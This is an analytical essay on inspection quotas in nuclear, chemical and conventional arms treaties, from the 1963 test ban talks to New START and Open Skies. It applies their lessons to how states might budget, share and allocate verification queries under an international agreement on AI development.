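By 1963 the scientific basis for the quota was thinner. At one inspection for every five unidentified events, a quota of seven would imply 35 such events a year. The American delegate at Geneva called the quota a move to meet the Soviet position and did not justify it by that ratio. A British minister told Parliament that seven was acceptable on "present scientific data", provided the two sides could agree on the rules for inspections (Hansard, 1963).

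Soviet diplomats said openly that their figure was political. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors* (1963) records Semyon Tsarapkin explaining that two or three inspections were a gesture of goodwill to help the Americans with their domestic difficulties. When William Foster, the chief American negotiator, suggested that both sides could accept some number "x", Tsarapkin answered that there was no "x" for his side.

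### Why Khrushchev thought three would be enough

In December 1962, Khrushchev told President Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated two to four inspections would be acceptable. Dean had supposedly said this on 30 October to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kuznetsov later gave the figure as three.

In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean (1963) denied it. By his account, Kuznetsov asked in late October whether two or three inspections would be enough. Dean replied "emphatically no", but added that the Americans would be reasonable if the Soviets accepted the principle of compulsory inspection. When they met again in November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number, and Dean said that this meant closer to eight to ten.

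Dean wrote this about three months later, when he had a reputation to defend. No American record of the October conversation exists, but an American interpreter supported his denial. Even if Dean's account is accurate, a hopeful listener could have misunderstood him, since "small" and "reasonable" could easily describe three inspections. Jacobson and Stein add that Western officials and politicians often contradicted one another in public, which could have encouraged Soviet leaders to wait for better terms.

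The misunderstanding left each leader expecting the other to move next. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Americans had come down from 12 to 20 inspections to eight to ten, and that he had hoped for an equivalent Soviet move. Khrushchev replied that agreeing to two or three was itself a serious step. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, he told Western visitors that he had used up his political credit with his colleagues to get them to accept three.

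### What three or seven inspections could catch

Suppose U tremors in a year remain unidentified and one of them is a disguised test. If inspectors choose q tremors at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, their chance of catching it is q/U. The table also shows the chance of catching at least one of five tests. The rows for 60 and 100 tremors use the two ends of the American scale. In the row for 35, seven inspections would still cover a fifth of the tremors.

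| Unidentified events | One test, 3 inspections | One test, 7 inspections | Five tests, 3 inspections | Five tests, 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 9% | 20% | 38% | 70% |
| 60 | 5% | 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% | 14% | 31% |

Neither quota would have been likely to catch a single test. Senator Hubert Humphrey, whom the Czechoslovak delegate quoted in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1963), argued that a cheater would need a series of tests to gain a military advantage. Seven inspections would be much more likely to catch at least one test in a series, but they would still miss every test in a series of five about half the time if there were 60 events.

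A state caught after a test keeps what it learned, so Cankaya's stricter rule for deterrence applies. To deter a single test among 60 events, the penalty would have to be more than 20 times the gain under three inspections, and more than about nine times under seven. The choice between three and seven therefore mattered for a single test only if the penalty was between about nine and 20 times the gain.

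The true number of events in 1963 is uncertain. The range of 60 to 100 covered only tremors above the threshold, but the West's proposed treaty of August 1962 banned underground tests of every size, and a small test could have been concealed among many more tremors. Vela's findings, however, suggested a lower number.

Inspectors could also do better than random choice, because they would visit the most suspicious tremors first. If other intelligence let them rule out half of the 60 events without ruling out the test, three inspections would have a 10 percent chance of catching it, almost as good as seven at random. But inspectors might find nothing even at the right place. Harold Brown, a scientific adviser to the American delegation, wrote in 1959 that on-site inspection had a "very small" probability of success.

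Dean had another objection to a quota of two or three inspections. He told Kuznetsov that the Americans could never be without one in reserve, and that once they had used one there would be a great debate about whether they could use the rest, so in practice they would have only one. Dresher's inspector faces the same difficulty with the last check.

### Wiesner's attempt to satisfy both sides

One proposal would have let each side keep its own number of inspections. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner told Kennedy in 1963 that 38 percent of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and another 35 percent in Kamchatka. Both are in the country's remote far east, and Wiesner thought they contained little that the Soviet Union needed to hide.

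He suggested accepting Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and adding two that could be used only in the Kuriles. He argued that this would deter cheating about as well as five inspections that could be used anywhere. The arithmetic supports his argument, because inspectors who spread five visits evenly over all Soviet earthquakes would make 1.9 of them in the Kuriles anyway.

Wiesner also wanted to count inspections over five years, with 15 for the whole country and ten more for the Kuriles. Each year would have allowed at most four from the first group and three from the second. This limit addressed a Soviet objection that the Americans might use every inspection in the first year and then abandon the treaty. Khrushchev could have said that he had agreed to an average of three a year across the country, while Kennedy could have told the Senate that up to seven were possible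 in a single year. The flexibility would also have made it harder to tell when cheating was safe.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already mentioned a quota covering several years in a joint letter to Khrushchev, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report in Papers Past, put the Western offer at 30 inspections over seven years, although the reporter's sources only believed this was the figure.

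### What an inspection would involve

Secretary of State Dean Rusk complained that the two sides were arguing about a number without having settled "the number of what?" The American delegate at Geneva, Charles Stelle, gave his government's answer in March 1963:

- The Americans and British would choose which Soviet tremors to inspect, and the Soviet Union would choose among theirs. The choosing side first had to locate the tremor with data from at least four seismic stations and show that it did not meet agreed criteria for a natural event.
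- Inspectors could search an ellipse of up to 500 square kilometres, extending no more than 15 kilometres from its centre. The Americans had earlier wanted 700 to 800 square kilometres.
- A team would have 20 to 28 members. Fourteen technical experts, and the leader, would come from the other nuclear side, and the rest from countries outside the two military alliances. The host could send as many observers as there were inspectors.
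- The team could search from low-flying aircraft, on the ground and below the surface. If it wanted to drill, its leader had to say so within five weeks.

These rules determined how much each inspection was worth. Seven inspections might deter a cheater if the inspectors could drill, but not if they were only given guided tours. But the Soviet delegates refused to discuss the rules until the West accepted their number, and the West would not settle on a number until it knew the rules. Both positions made sense as bargaining, since Tsarapkin suspected that technical discussions were a way to push the number up, and Foster did not want a quota of inspections that proved impossible to carry out.

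### Whether the inspectors would be spies

Khrushchev told Kennedy at their Vienna meeting in June 1961 that any more than three inspections a year would be espionage. In March 1963 he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one". His stance was partly a bargaining position, but his fear of espionage was probably real. Soviet counterintelligence had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, an officer who had given the West highly significant information about Soviet military strength. Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union.

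The American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, thought Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles. But in a 1962 telegram that appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Thompson wrote that Khrushchev's stronger motive was probably to conceal how weak he was. Khrushchev's memoirs support this. He wrote that inspectors would have discovered that "we were in a relatively weak position". This kind of secret is hard to protect by limiting visits, because a few well-placed observations might reveal it.

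Western governments replied that the rules could keep inspectors away from military secrets. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable security measures during the journey to the site, as long as inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. Seven inspection areas, each an ellipse of 500 square kilometres, would cover less than 0.02 percent of Soviet territory. An inspection also required a real tremor, so the Americans could not simply send a team to a suspected missile base.

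The host could exclude a sensitive defence installation from the search. The other side could then inspect the rest of the area or cancel the visit without it counting against the quota. Exclusions only partly protected the host's secrets, because the host had to report each one and so reveal that something important was there. A cheater could also have used an exclusion to hide a test site, although the Americans proposed to treat abuse as grounds for leaving the treaty.

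Confining inspections to earthquake zones would have protected more secrets. Kennedy rejected that limit because a tremor in a region that rarely had earthquakes would be the most suspicious.

### Why the talks ended in a partial ban

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of three inspections and proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could verify with its own instruments. Two weeks later in Moscow, American and British envoys offered safeguards against espionage, and Khrushchev compared the offer to a cat promising not to eat mice. The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It contained no inspection quota, and underground testing became routine.

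The gap between three and seven inspections is probably the weakest explanation for the failure to ban all tests, though it is the simplest. In January, Kennedy had authorised Foster to settle at five, but the Soviet negotiators showed no interest in any number above three. If both governments had otherwise been ready to sign, it would be odd for them to give up over a difference of two inspections.

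The unsettled rules were a more serious obstacle. Burr and Montford think other problems would probably have prevented agreement even if the two sides had compromised on the number of inspections. The National Academies are less certain. They conclude that the Americans would have had to simplify their elaborate procedures and the Soviet Union would have had to allow much more access, but they find it hard to judge whether a political decision by top leaders could have achieved this.

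Domestic opposition best explains why neither leader openly proposed five inspections. Some participants saw five as the natural compromise, but Kennedy faced resistance from the military, the weapons laboratories and powerful members of Congress. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States needed to test in all environments to achieve or maintain superiority in nuclear weapons. More inspections could not have answered that objection, because the Chiefs wanted to keep testing. Khrushchev also had colleagues to persuade, if his account of his lost political credit was honest.

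It is also possible that the Soviet Union never wanted a complete ban. Thompson predicted in 1962 that Khrushchev would accept one or two inspections at most, and probably none. Wiesner could not tell whether Khrushchev opposed a ban, was driving a hard bargain, or was politically unable to accept more than three inspections. Jacobson and Stein find the Soviet offers too hedged to show whether Moscow was ever entirely willing to admit inspectors. They also blame the United States for never making an offer generous enough to find out.

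## Splitting the budget among parties and sites

In 1963 the two sides argued over a single quota that would apply equally to both. Later treaties did set quotas, and most had to divide them among parties of different sizes.

| Treaty | Yearly limit | Who picks the target |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces | 20 inspections per side, later 15, then 10 | the other side |
| New START | 18 per side, in two types | the other side |
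| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 15% of a state's listed units and sites, after the early years | other member states |
| Open Skies | 2 to 42 flights over each state or group | other member states |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (ordinary chemical plants) | 3 plus 5% of a state's plant sites, at most 20 | an international secretariat, by weighted lottery |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (not in force) | none | any member state, if 30 of 51 council members agree |

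### Equal numbers for two rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union the same inspection rights. Under the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), each side could make 20 inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. Neither could use more than half of a year's inspections in any one basing country, meaning an ally that hosted the other side's missiles. This limit kept the burden from falling on a single ally, but a cheater also knew the most inspections it could face there each year.

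The quota covered only checks on current and former missile bases and support sites. Outside the quota, inspectors also counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and continuously monitored one factory on each side. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) recounts that for thirteen years, thirty Americans checked every truck that left the Soviet factory in Votkinsk. Constant evidence about new missiles probably made a shrinking quota easier to accept.

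Governments can easily defend an equal quota at home, but it favours the side with more sites. Twenty inspections cover 80 percent of the sites in a country with 25 but only 20 percent in a country with 100.

New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011, gave both sides the same inspection quota and divided it by type. Each side could make up to ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases for deployed missiles and bombers, and up to eight "Type Two" inspections of non-deployed systems, so neither could use all 18 at the most sensitive bases.

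An earlier treaty, START I, had allowed 28 inspections a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that nothing had been lost, because one Type One inspection could verify data that previously required two inspections, and because the new quota of 18 covered 35 Russian sites instead of 70 sites in four countries. It quoted Admiral Mullen, then the top American military officer, who said there were almost twice as many inspections per facility. If each inspection counts once, the annual rate rose only from 0.40 to 0.51 per site. If each Type One inspection counts as two, the rate doubled to 0.80. Negotiators would face the same problem when comparing query budgets, because 18 broad questions can reveal more than 28 narrow ones.

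A country could use up its inspections of one type before it reached the total limit. *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two* reports that as of October, partway through the treaty's second year, the United States had made 14 of its 18 inspections and Russia had made 12. The United States had only one Type One inspection left for that year and could not convert its three remaining Type Two inspections into Type One inspections.

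The system broke down over access rather than the number of inspections. Both governments stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. It claimed that American sanctions made compliance too difficult, according to JURIST's *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims* (2023). The Arms Control Association also describes Russian complaints about reciprocal access. An equal right to inspect is of little use to a party whose inspectors cannot travel, and a party that wants to stop inspections can use travel problems as an excuse.

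Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States barred Russian inspectors in response. Each side then had zero inspections, which restored parity but did not replace the missing evidence. NTI's *The End of New START* notes that American officials detected no Russian breakout from the treaty's main limits, but in three successive annual reports they could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on deployed strategic weapons.

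### Quotas that grow with the number of sites

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and combat aircraft in many countries, so a single inspection quota would have made little sense. The *Protocol on Inspection* (Federation of American Scientists) required each state to list its "objects of verification", such as regiments, separately located battalions and storage sites. Each state's passive quota, the number of inspections it had to accept, was 20 percent of the number of objects on its list in the first 120 days, 10 percent a year during three years of arms reductions, 20 percent in the next 120 days, and 15 percent a year after that. Every state had to accept at least one inspection a year.

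States could also demand challenge inspections, in which a team searched an area of up to 65 square kilometres that the routine visits did not cover. In the treaty's final phase, a state had to accept challenges of up to 23 percent of its routine quota. Each challenge used up one routine inspection, so investigating a suspicion meant giving up a scheduled check.

A percentage quota gives states a reason to list fewer objects. An army with 400 objects would have to accept 60 inspections a year, but if it regrouped the same tanks into 300 larger units, it would have to accept only 45. The definition of an object limited such regrouping, because a battalion at its own location counted separately even if it belonged to a larger regiment.

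The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how many inspections a state can receive each year at plants that make chemicals with wide civilian uses. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets the limit at three plus 5 percent of the number of plant sites the state has declared, or 20 if that is lower. A state reaches the 20-inspection ceiling at 340 sites. For some of these chemicals, the annex also limits each site to two inspections a year, not counting challenge inspections.

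Suppose one site in a country is breaking the rules. If inspectors choose sites at random, use the whole quota and visit no site twice, their chance of reaching it within a year is:

| Sites in the country | Flat quota of 20 | 15% of sites | 3 plus 5%, at most 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 20% | 15% | 8% |
| 400 | 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 15% | 2% |

The percentage rule gives every site the same chance of inspection, but the country with 1,000 sites has to accept 150 inspections. The chemical formula requires fewer inspections in countries with large industries, so each site there is less likely to be inspected. Once a country has more than 340 sites, declaring more harmless plants lowers the chance of inspection at each of the others, much as adding trivial jobs to an archive makes each of the other records less likely to be checked.

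Whether a flat quota or a percentage is better depends on whether violations are larger in larger countries. If a violation always involves the same number of sites or records, the quota must grow in proportion to the total to keep the chance of detection steady. If it always involves the same share, a flat quota works almost equally well at any size. A secret training run of a given size resembles the fixed-number case, which favours a percentage.

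The chemical rules also prevent rivals from choosing which plants are inspected. Software at the secretariat picks plants at random, weighted by a fair geographical spread and by what the secretariat knows about each plant. The two weights can conflict, because a fair spread may send inspectors to a country with few plants when the secretariat's information favors inspecting elsewhere.

### A vote instead of a number

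The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty sets no quota on inspections. A state that suspects a nuclear test sends a request to an Executive Council of 51 members, and the inspection goes ahead if at least 30 vote for it. According to the treaty text from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the ban, the request must be based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations, lawfully gathered national intelligence, or both. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain the event before the council decides.

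Once an inspection has begun, the team reports within 25 days and may continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop it. Drilling, or an extension beyond 60 days, needs a majority in favour. The council can suspend the inspection rights of a state that abuses them, which discourages states from using inspections to look for secrets without limiting the number of inspections in advance.

Requiring a vote favors a suspected state that has allies, since 22 members can block an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. It also sets no firm limit on how much an inspected state might reveal over the years. Baker (2023) notes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the treaty has not entered into force and is not on track to do so, so nobody knows how the rule would work in practice.

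In an AI agreement, a council vote could work for intrusive steps, such as opening a flagged record, but it suits routine queries badly. Random checks deter a cheater because they need no accusation, and requiring the council to approve each check would turn it into an accusation.

### When verifiers share their answers

When several verifiers have separate quotas, they can pool what they learn, a problem that does not arise between two rivals. Suppose three governments may each ask the same developer's auditor 40 questions, each with four possible verdicts. Each government can learn at most 80 bits alone, but together they can learn up to 240. By dividing the work of extracting a 256-bit encryption key, they could narrow it to about 65,000 possibilities, which a computer could try almost instantly.

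The developer cannot tell whether its verifiers share what they learn, and signed verdicts like those of Rowstron's auditor are easy to pass on. The leakage cap therefore has to cover the developer's answers to all parties combined. A limit on each verifier protects the developer only if the number of verifiers is also fixed.

Passive quotas work this way, most clearly in the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Government of Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) lists the quotas as 42 flights a year over the United States, 42 over Russia and Belarus as a group, 12 over each of several middle-sized countries, including Germany and Ukraine, and as few as two over Portugal. The United States and Russia have since left the treaty.

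Each state also had an active quota of flights over other states, which could not exceed its passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept over its own territory. Any two states had the right to the same number of flights over each other, and no state could use more than half of another's passive quota. In the first distribution, the United States received eight flights over Russia and Belarus, and Germany received three.

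Under the treaty, any member state could request copies of the images from any flight, so the 42-flight limit capped what all the members could learn together. Camera resolution could be no better than 30 centimetres, which limited how much each flight revealed. The observed state could also get copies, so it could know exactly what it had revealed. An AI developer should likewise receive every verdict its auditor sends out.

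States that formed a group could redistribute active quotas among themselves while keeping their own passive quotas. The same arrangement would suit query budgets, because verifiers could trade the right to ask questions without increasing any developer's leakage.

A shared cap disadvantages verifiers that arrive late. In the example with three governments, a cap of 80 bits on the developer's total means they share 40 questions. If two allies use all 40 by June, the third can ask nothing until the next period. Under Open Skies, the third could still have requested the allies' images, though not chosen where the aircraft flew.

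Losing that choice matters little when the checks are random. Forty checks have a 33 percent chance of exposing the violation in the running example, whoever draws them. Every verifier can rely on the result if a public lottery chose the records and the auditor signed the verdicts. If the three governments instead made about 13 checks each and kept the verdicts to themselves, each would have only a 12 percent chance of exposing the violation. If the cap already assumes that they share, they may as well do so. The late verifier does lose something when the questions are free-form, because its allies may not have asked about its concerns.

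An inspected party could also exploit a shared cap by inviting allies to use it up. The treaty on European forces let a state inspect another member of its own group up to five times a year, and these inspections counted against the inspected state's passive quota. A state with 100 objects had to accept 15 inspections a year, so on a plain reading three allies could have used all 15 and left none for a rival. A state could refuse to let any one country use more than half of its quota, but that rule protected the inspected state and did not require it to refuse an ally.

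An AI agreement could prevent this by reserving part of each developer's passive quota for verifiers outside that developer's alliance. It could also have all verifiers share one sample of routine checks that no single verifier controls, and divide only the free-form questions among governments.

Under Open Skies, if a flight ended early, the observing state could keep the images only if the flight counted against both quotas. A verifier that abandons a session should similarly have to count the verdicts it has already received against its query budget.

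### Dividing checks among sites

A verifier with a fixed number of checks also has to decide where to make them. Suppose a developer has one data centre with 10,000 job records and two with 5,000 each, and a violation would involve 100 records at any one of them. The verifier has 400 checks.

| How the verifier uses 400 checks | Detection at the large site | Detection at either small site |
|---|---|---|
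| About 133 at each site | 74% | 93% |
| 200 at the large site, 100 at each small one | 87% | 87% |
| No more than 150 at any site (150, 125, 125) | 78% | 92% |
| All 400 at one site picked at random | 33% | 33% |

A developer that knows the split will cheat where detection is least likely, so the lowest figure in each row is the one that matters. An equal split uses checks at the small sites, where they do nothing to deter cheating at the large one. With an equal split, the verifier would need 600 checks to reach an 87 percent chance of detection at every site.

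The best split here is to check 2 percent of the records at every site, so that the developer gains nothing by moving the violation or scattering the 100 records over several sites. If hashes of all the records are in one list, the verifier can draw 400 from the whole list and ignore the sites. Treaty inspectors cannot do this because they have to travel. The last row of the table shows how much worse the verifier does when all the checks are concentrated on one visit.

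The split should change if some checks are less reliable than others. Suppose the auditor at one of the small sites recognises only half of the bad records, perhaps because the jobs there use unfamiliar software. With 100 checks, the chance of detection at that site would fall to 63 percent. Assigning 160 checks to the large site, 80 to the reliable small site and 160 to the unreliable one would bring the chance at all three to about 80 percent.

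Other evidence about a site can also justify giving it a smaller share of the checks. Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification to reinforce weak points, including security features in chips, devices that tap network traffic, sensors that measure power use, and interviews with staff. If another layer had an independent 50 percent chance of exposing a violation at one of the small sites, the verifier could shift 26 of that site's checks to the other two. The detection probability would then be about 89 percent at all three, up from 87 percent at the sites without the extra layer.

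*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together, and that verifiers may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. If the verifier ignored the small sites on the grounds that nobody could train a dangerous model there, it could use all 400 checks at the large site and raise detection there to 98 percent. But a developer that split its run between the two unchecked sites would face no chance of detection from the queries.

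No split of the queries covers hidden data centres, which the verifier has to find by other means.

### Two states and a few developers

In an AI agreement, companies would hold many of the secrets, and the United States and China need not have the same number of companies. This complicates equal quotas on the model of New START, although such quotas seem to fit Scher and Thiergart's framing of much of the problem as how the two states would check each other.

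Suppose one state has three large developers, another has two, and each developer has 10,000 records. If each state accepts 400 checks, split evenly among its developers, each developer would face about 133 checks in the first state and 200 in the second. The chance of detecting a 100-record violation at a given developer would be 74 percent in the first state and 87 percent in the second. If every developer accepted 200 checks instead, the chances would be equal, but the first state would have to accept 600 checks and the second only 400.

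A limit for each developer fits the purpose better, since it gives an equal chance of detection and caps the leakage of each company's secrets separately. The state with more developers would reveal more in total, and its negotiators would certainly point this out. They could propose a formula like the chemical one, whose ceiling favours a large industry, but the state could then move a secret project to whichever company was checked least under that ceiling.

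The agreement would also have to say whose quota is used when an auditor queries a data centre abroad. The treaty on European forces had a similar problem with troops stationed in an allied country. It counted routine inspections of them against the quota of the state that sent them, and challenge inspections against the quota of the state whose territory was searched. For AI, the natural equivalent is to count routine queries against the developer whose jobs the auditor reads. Otherwise a company could move its work to a country with quota to spare.

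Secrets of unequal value are harder to handle than unequal numbers. A developer that is well ahead has more to lose from each answer. Suppose the leader accepts a cap of 20 bits a quarter and its rival accepts 80. At two bits per verdict, the leader can answer ten queries and the rival 40. If reciprocity limited both to ten single-record checks, the detection probability would be below 10 percent for each.

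Pooling verdicts could let the leader leak less than its rival while both face the same chance of detection. The leader could release ten verdicts, each covering 23 records, and its rival 38 verdicts, each covering six. Both would then face about a 90 percent chance of detection. However, if an alarm occurred, investigators would have to look through 23 of the leader's records, compared with six of the rival's.

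The rival may still object that the leader answers fewer queries. According to Baker, negotiators of nuclear inspections had to limit partiality and protect industrial competitiveness as well as secrets. An equal chance of detection is a fairer standard than an equal number of queries, but it is harder to explain to a legislature.

### Who would do the inspecting

Two teams at a 2026 research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre studied who inspects whom. Both used a database of 99 verification mechanisms from treaties made between 1959 and 2015, though one team counts 33 treaties and the other 31. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of the 61 mechanisms from bilateral treaties. In multilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 53 percent of cases, a body created by the treaty inspected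 them in 26 percent, and an existing outside body did so in 21 percent.

Institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge verifications, the most confrontational kind, although they ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters. But 13 cases is a small sample, and challenge inspections may be common in multilateral treaties for other reasons. The counts also describe only what negotiators chose and do not measure how well it worked.

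Chennery and colleagues would begin with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments and prepare for an international inspectorate later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new organisation for a multilateral treaty. They argue that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The organisation would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong.

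The choice between a bilateral agreement and an international body determines who sees the answers to queries. In a bilateral agreement, each state holds its own queries and sees every answer. An international body could hold the entire budget and tell governments only whether a developer complied, which would greatly reduce the threat of governments pooling their answers. However, some of the body's staff might pass the developer's secrets to their home governments.

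*Article X* of a draft treaty against dangerous AI development, published by If Anyone Builds It, would let an international agency make up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any party's territory. Each inspection would need credible information and a majority vote of an executive council. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and both the host and the party that requested the inspection would have to approve the team. The inspectors could tell the council only what was relevant to the treaty.

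The council can change the draft's limit of 20 visits by a simple majority, so no country could treat it as a firm cap on leakage. The limit is also the same whether a country has one data centre or hundreds. Because the inspected country must approve the team, it could cause delays by rejecting inspectors, although lists agreed in advance would help. The article does not limit how many questions inspectors could ask during a visit.

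Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. They argue that states often decline to accuse a violator that has a powerful patron, so verification cannot depend on anyone's willingness to accuse. Automatic triggers would solve that problem, but if they drew on a fixed quota, a developer could run harmless jobs that looked suspicious until it had used up all 20 inspections, then cheat for the rest of the year. It would be safer to have the sealed auditor examine each anomaly first and to count an inspection against the quota only if the anomaly remained unexplained.

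The parties will need to revise any division of the budget frequently. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast chemical weapons rules that have largely held since 1997 with AI capabilities that change every six to 24 months. The parties could copy a procedure from Open Skies, whose members reviewed the active quotas every year. If they could not agree on a state's share within three weeks, the previous year's figures stayed in force. This kept the system running through disputes, but it also let any state that liked its current share block a change.
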